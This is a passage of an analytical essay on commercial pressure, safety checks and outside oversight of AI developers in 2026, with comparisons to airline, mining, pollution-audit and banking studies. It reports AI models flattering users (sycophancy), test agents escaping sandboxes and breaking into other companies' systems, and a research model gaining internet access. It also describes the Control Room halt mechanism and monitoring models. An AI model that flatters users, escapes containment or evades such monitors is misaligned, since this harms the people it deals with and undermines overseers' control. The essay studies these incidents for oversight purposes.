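OpenAI then tested the update, and its automated tests generally gave good results. But none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, the technical term for this behaviour. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its written principles for models discouraged the behaviour. It was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process.

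The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who received the update seemed to like it. The test was very unlikely to detect the problem, because people often enjoy flattery, so more flattery would have improved the result.

The only warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch. Some said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable figures and launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

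The launch began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The quick reversal limited the harm, and was possible because OpenAI still had a working older version and monitored the model after the launch.

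OpenAI's account does not mention revenue, a rival's product or a deadline. A commercial motive is plausible, because a chatbot that people like probably keeps more customers, and both the training and the launch decision gave weight to what users liked. But the record shows only that OpenAI trusted a measure of popularity over its testers' judgement. Such a preference can favour the business without anyone deciding to put profit first, a pattern that Rasmussen and Vaughan would both recognise.

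Afterward OpenAI changed its launch rules:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' impressions and the user figures look good.
- The launch process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

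The first rule would have mattered most in April, because it gives the testers' doubts a formal role. It still works only if managers take a vague complaint seriously when the figures are good. A stronger version would require a named person outside the product team to answer such complaints in writing before launch.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI has also accepted delays. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest training run was on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

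OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the decision. First, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, agents escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, while OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for testing. Second, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had.

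The framework seems to have had a real effect here, since OpenAI had committed in 2025 to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. The pause was narrower than a complete halt, but the evidence in August was still preliminary. OpenAI could also decide for itself which safeguards were adequate, and so when it could continue.

OpenAI's new protections had a continuing cost. Monitoring the riskiest work added about 20% to the computing it required, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On a job that used $10 million of computing, that would be another $2 million. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers. Anthropic said its existing safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

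OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the same time. It told reporters that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is a fair reason to update it, and OpenAI had written in the 2025 version that it expected to do so before any model became Critical. But the first Critical model arrived before the new rules, so the company was revising its strictest requirements while they applied to one of its valuable products.

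OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and that the company uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. Models must also pass one review before they move from research to staff use, and another before public release. The September incident suggests that the August measures had left gaps, but also that OpenAI was willing to stop again within weeks of restarting.

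These pauses are good evidence that commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns, but weaker evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of its own interests, because another break-in could have led to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers.

### Safety cases and a central stop

In September OpenAI also said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but says they may be less rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

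A safety case requires a company to state its assumptions, which reviewers can then challenge. At Boeing, for example, it could have exposed the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. But Boeing did not tell the regulator about its own test result that contradicted this assumption, and reviewers cannot properly judge a safety case without access to such results.

OpenAI's central halt system, called Control Room, is a more concrete safeguard. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works as follows:

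1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks to run the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says a stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. The system already covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other jobs.

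If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This is valuable because a failure of the safeguard stops the work instead of leaving it unprotected, and it gives staff a strong reason to repair the system quickly. Knight Capital had no such arrangement for its router.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor triggers a stop, so the system cannot help with an undetected problem. It is a hard limit on the models, but OpenAI's managers can decide when to use it and when to let a job resume.

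OpenAI has since asked for rules that would bind its competitors too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) recounts that the company described its pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. It proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards work before going beyond agreed levels of capability. Shared rules would remove much of the excuse that Anthropic gave in February. But OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass the check, questions that Anthropic had struggled to answer for its own models.

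## Studies of financial pressure and independent checking

OpenAI's complaint that a careful developer falls behind its rivals is hard to test, because only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Disaster investigations lack broad comparisons, but economists have made them across many airlines, factories, mines and banks. The economists mostly measured physical harm or financial losses, and few of the safeguards they studied involved software.

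### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) the year before. She used the earlier year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits.

An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early and mid-1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer accident in every four million flights.

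Rose also compared each airline with itself over time, because good managers might produce both high profits and safe flights even if money had no effect on safety. The link between profits and safety was stronger in this comparison, so differences in management between airlines probably do not explain it.

The main weakness of Rose's study is that accidents are rare. The average airline in the sample had between one and two a year, and her basic estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect seemed strongest at small airlines, and she found no clear effect at large ones. She cites a study by Evans of 105 airlines, whose estimate was almost the same and also imprecise.

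Rose tried to get around the problem by using reports of less serious incidents, which are far more common. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, but at large airlines higher profits were associated with more of them. These figures depend on what airlines choose to report. International flights appeared to have almost no incidents, which Rose thought was at least partly due to missing reports.

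### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Workplace injuries are common enough to allow more precise comparisons. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely figures vary), its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average. That is a larger effect than earlier researchers had found for safety inspections that end in a penalty.

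Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to demonstrate to investors. But debt and injuries might also be linked for other reasons. Heavy machinery, for example, is dangerous and makes good security for a loan, so companies that use it may have both more debt and more injuries.

Cohn and Wardlaw examined three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries generally fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by about 8% to 12%. Companies were not assigned to these events at random, so a hidden difference between them could have affected the results. But it would have to produce the same pattern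 in all three cases, because a company's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer violations of safety rules at companies with more debt, which seems to contradict this. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that a company can cut spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. The second point is also a good reason not to judge safety by compliance alone.

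When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lender gains power over it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that the resulting pressure to cut costs made workplaces less safe.

Safety can also worsen when business is good. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (2022), Charles, Johnson and colleagues studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and safety violations increased substantially. But when a change in prices gave a mine more cash without making its current output more valuable, injuries fell.

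The difference is in the cost of stopping work. Suppose a mine loses 10 tonnes of output while it repairs the guard on a conveyor belt. The repair costs $1,000 in sales at $100 a tonne and $2,000 at $200 a tonne, though the mine can more easily afford it at the higher price. A company may therefore neglect safety because it is short of money or because delay has become expensive. Boeing, which spent billions buying back its own shares while developing the 737 MAX, fits the second description much better.

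### Companies close to a target

Managers dislike missing share analysts' earnings forecasts, even slightly. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared American companies that met or just beat these forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates were higher in the first group, by roughly 12% according to Magelssen (2017). Companies in that group had also increased employees' workloads and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending.

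The pattern suggests that managers take more risks when a small saving can decide whether they reach a target. If a shortage of money were the only problem, injuries should be most common at companies that missed their forecasts. But the researchers could not observe managers' decisions. A surge in orders might have led to longer working hours and more injuries while raising earnings just enough to meet the forecast, without anyone choosing to cut safety. Some companies may also have cut safety and still missed their forecasts, so the comparison could understate the effect.

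A later study of airlines found a similar pattern. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Peter Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their performance was far above or far below their goal. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's performance differed from its goal.

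This conflicts with Rose's finding at the lower end, where she would expect more accidents. She tested for a steady rise or fall, so she could have missed a peak in the middle, and the two studies cover different decades. Both link finances to accidents, but a regulator would choose different airlines to inspect depending on which study it followed.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on independent checking comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required many polluting factories to submit an audit every year, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the likely cost of taking all the measurements, so many auditors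 were probably inventing some of their figures.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another system. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, left about half under the old rules, and changed four things for the rest:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
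2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

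Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise checks at factories still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the colleges' repeat readings were over it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Measure | Factory chose and paid auditor | New system |
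|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings of all pollutants actually within the limit, about six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% |

The new system, under which factories could no longer replace their auditors or decide their pay, cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were much less likely to report compliance at the factories assigned to them under the new system than at those under the old one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

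Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but the last row of the table shows almost no increase in the number of readings within the limit. The improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator kept its most severe measures, such as ordering a factory's electricity cut off, mainly for extreme cases, so a factory slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on getting below it.

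The size of the fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty factories. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because other samples from the same factories were also very high. The effect on auditors' honesty is better established than the effect on pollution.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The changes also seem to depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them, and checks alone would leave factories free to choose lenient auditors. Companies that copy only one part of the system probably won't get the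 same result.

The trial lasted two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the readings might have begun to collude with auditors. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, Gujarat's regulator approved similar reforms in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015.

### Rating agencies that departed from their model

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, because the companies whose securities they rated chose and paid them. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) from 1997 to 2007. A CDO pools loans and other debts and sells claims on them in layers. Investors in the top layer are paid first, so an agency may give that layer its highest rating, AAA, even if some of the debts are risky.

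One leading agency used a model to calculate how much of each CDO could safely be rated AAA, and its staff then adjusted the result. Griffin and Tang reported in a 2009 draft that 84% of the adjustments were upward and that the average adjustment added AAA securities worth 12.1% of the CDO. The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest increases. For the lowest fifth, the model's AAA share averaged 42.6%, but the agency approved 69.4%. On a $1 billion CDO, that difference would mean another $268 million of debt rated AAA.

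CDOs with larger staff adjustments to the model's results later suffered worse downgrades. If the staff had been correcting the model's mistakes, those CDOs should have done no worse than the others. Human judgement can improve on a model, for example when a CDO has an unusually good manager, but neither managers' experience nor protections such as insurance explained the adjustments.

These data come from one agency and do not show why its staff made the adjustments. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* provides some evidence of a motive. It found that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. An issuer could take its business to that competitor, so an agency that kept to its model's result risked losing the fee.

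Duflo and colleagues also mention a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake. This is consistent with the results from Gujarat, although it was not a randomised trial.

### The standing of risk managers

Checks inside a company cannot be independent in the same way, since the company employs the checkers. Internal checks may still work if the checkers have enough rank to resist the people they check. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at 72 large American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. The index reflects the risk officer's importance within the bank, including rank and pay, and the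 quality of board oversight.

Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher index in one year also tended to have lower tail risk the next year. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a related study of mortgage lenders, which found fewer defaults at lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' total pay.

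The main difficulty is that a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk managers more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than others did afterwards, which suggests their attitude to risk was hard to change. The link between stronger risk management and lower risk remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. But a bank that became more cautious might still have reduced its risks and promoted its risk manager in the same year.

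The US Dodd-Frank Act allowed a stricter test by requiring banking groups with more than $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Publicly traded banks had until July 2015 to set up the committee, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024) compared changes in risk at banks affected by the law and banks that were not, and compared banks just above and just below the size thresholds. It found no evidence that either requirement changed how much risk banks took.

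Both findings could be right, because a legally required risk officer may have as little influence as JPMorgan's model reviewers had. Ellul and Yerramilli themselves considered that banks might appoint risk managers mainly to satisfy supervisors. But the Dodd-Frank study was better designed to separate cause from effect, so it should lower confidence that strong risk managers made some banks do better in the crisis.

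*Risk governance*, another study of American banks, found significantly better performance at banks whose boards adopted "risk appetite" practices, in which directors set how much risk the bank should take. This is again an association, and better-run banks may have been more willing to adopt the practices.

### Who uncovers fraud

When formal checks fail, employees may know about the problem before anyone outside. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists and industry-specific regulators each exposed 13%.

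Employees had good reason to stay silent. Of those who spoke up and were publicly named, 82% said they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had lost important duties. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA feared similar consequences.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under American law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Such cases are common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. The industries also differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

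The sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed. If an auditor privately persuaded a company to correct its accounts, the case would not appear, and the study would understate auditors' contribution. The study also concerns fraud, where an employee can point to a false statement. An engineer who thinks a test was inadequate has a weaker claim to a reward and may break a confidentiality agreement by speaking.

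### Differences between factories and software

A second team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same instruments and compare the result with a legal limit. Software is in one way easier to recheck, because a company can save the exact version the first tester used and let another tester repeat the tests. But many possible harms from AI have no agreed test or limit, so two honest testers might disagree, and it would be hard to say which deserved a bonus for accuracy.

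Random assignment also works best when there are many competent auditors. The Gujarat trial began with 42 auditing firms, but few organisations can examine the most capable AI models, and each needs time to learn how a new model works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor must do a lot of work to understand a client. Accurate reports would also achieve less without an authority that could act on them, such as the Gujarat regulator, which could cut off a factory's power.

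The injury studies average the effects of separate decisions by many managers. An AI developer may make one decision about a model that millions of people then use, so an average effect of 5% or 10% gives little idea of how much harm that decision could do. Past accident rates are also a poor guide to harms that have never happened.

Commercial pressure could affect software more than these studies suggest. Workers who know that a factory is dangerous can demand higher wages, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that each standard deviation increase in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower company value. Owners therefore seem to bear part of the cost of unsafe workplaces, whereas the losses from a scam advertisement fall mainly on its victims.

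## Outside checks on AI developers

Auditors in the Gujarat trial reported more honestly once factories could no longer choose or pay them. AI developers still choose their own outside evaluators, though some evaluators refuse payment. Laws in the European Union and two US states apply whether or not a developer agrees, and Congress is considering bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

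### METR's staff at Anthropic

Outside testers used to see little more than the finished model, often shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, wants companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can examine its training, internal tests and records.

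In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in categories they defined beforehand. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design as examples. Anthropic decides what belongs in a category, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as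 long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

METR takes no payment for its assessments. It also refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, and relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR therefore cannot lose a fee by displeasing Anthropic, though it could still lose its access.

METR's first assessment under these terms examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the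 figure were 1.3 or three times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate for this subject, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to any rival. But it is also a commercial interest, and Anthropic itself decided what to redact on that basis.

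An earlier METR review had worse terms but fewer redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence, because greater access also leads to more redactions.

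Whether METR publishes findings that Anthropic would rather not hear is a better test of its independence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Boeing's authorized representatives, by contrast, kept comparable doubts inside the company.

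Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants.

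The essay appeared before METR's November reviews, which are some evidence that personal ties have not silenced METR. The point about authority is harder to answer. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot delay a release, and no law requires Anthropic to keep using METR. Anthropic compares METR to a resident bank examiner, but an examiner's warnings are backed by a regulator's legal powers.

Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture could supply many more people than METR, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report about a leading model might hurt its sales. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December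 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access at OpenAI is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

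| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of staff |
| Payment | None, but Anthropic supplies equipment and computing | None, but OpenAI supplies equipment and computing |
| What it can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | A handful of models, selected tests and records, and anything else OpenAI approves |
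| What it can publish | Its findings, minus redactions in set categories | Findings on released models only, minus redactions of non-public information |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| How it can end | Anthropic can withdraw access | The pilot runs for six weeks, with a larger one intended for 2027 |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these restrictions. OpenAI's worst incidents in 2026 involved models that it had not released, so a similar fault found in December would stay out of Transluce's public report. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The directors could then act on them, but the public would have to trust that they did.

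Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full-time, that is nearly four times as much labour as METR's first assessment at Anthropic. Apollo will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says it is essential that Apollo has the right to explain publicly the limits on its work.

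Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

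This rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings. But if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had dismissed a warning in an unrecorded meeting, Apollo could publish that only with OpenAI's agreement. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees had exposed more corporate frauds than auditors, so the rule restricts what may be the evaluators' best source.

OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. A delay makes sense while engineers fix a flaw that hackers could exploit, but it makes much less sense if the company releases the model in the meantime.

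Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This work may well make the models safer, but it is technical help, not an outside check.

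*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if companies give evaluators too little access or ignore their findings when making decisions.

### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models without a developer's invitation, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

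Public money pays for the European Commission's checks, and only the EU's legislators can take away its powers. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, which neither METR nor Transluce can do, but it cannot stop the developer from selling the same model elsewhere.

The Commission's power to act on what happens before a model goes on sale is less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

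The lawyers' argument has a real basis in the text of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing them, a duty that would mean little if it began only at release. The exemption is also weaker for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could take a model off the market but could do nothing about an unreleased one that had broken into a European company during testing.

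On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. An investigation could settle the dispute over the exemption, though perhaps slowly. The Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements had taken more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

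### Reporting laws in California and New York

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Partly because of the controversy over that bill, later state proposals focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, became law.

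California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This gives legal force to documents that companies used to write voluntarily. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law, which applies from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

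These laws depend on what companies disclose, since neither state stations inspectors at the companies or requires its approval before a model is released. They also define incidents narrowly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade control. Both laws might therefore exclude a case in which an agent enters another company's network but does no damage, although regulators need early warnings of this kind.

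California partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers. Its law bars developers from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Robbie Miller at Uber, who could only email the people in charge of the programme, would have benefited from something similar. But an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may have to rely on general employment law. New York's AI law has no whistleblower section.

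The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The laws probably put more pressure on companies by exposing them to lawsuits and bad publicity if they break a published promise.

A state legislature can repeal its own law, and Congress can override it. An override has been the more serious risk, because the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate the most capable models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts.

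### Three bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because it would have overridden so many state laws.

The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank which supported it, noted that the bill would still override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure.

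By December Trahan had revised the bill and two others had joined it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what happens before the government steps in:

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
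- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

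Whether a regulator can block models or must approve each one before sale would matter most when it is short of staff. If it has time to examine only two of five new models, the other three can go on sale if it only has the power to block, but must wait if approval is required. An approval rule thus fails safely, like OpenAI's Control Room, but it also creates strong pressure to approve models quickly. The 737 MAX needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration, which granted it without learning how powerful the plane's MCAS flight-control software had become.

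Of the three bills, none of which is law, SAFE AI comes closest to correcting the weaknesses of the current embedded evaluators. The government would choose the evaluators, and a developer could not dismiss them after an unfavorable report.

### Amodei's plan and the employees' letter

In November, Amodei set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause but wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

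A waiting period hurts a developer's competitive position much less if its rivals must wait too. Suppose one company is 30 days ahead of another. If it alone waits 75 days, it falls 45 days behind, but if both wait, it stays 30 days ahead. Anthropic cited the same problem in February when it dropped its commitment to pause, and a law requiring all developers to wait is the most obvious solution. The law would need to reach foreign developers as well, or the companies it covers would make the same argument about China.

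Some people who build these models also want a common limit to be possible. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were self-selected, so the letter does not show what most employees think. They also asked for the means to slow development rather than an immediate slowdown. Still, many of them presumably stand to gain from faster development, so their request is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

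### Objections to binding rules

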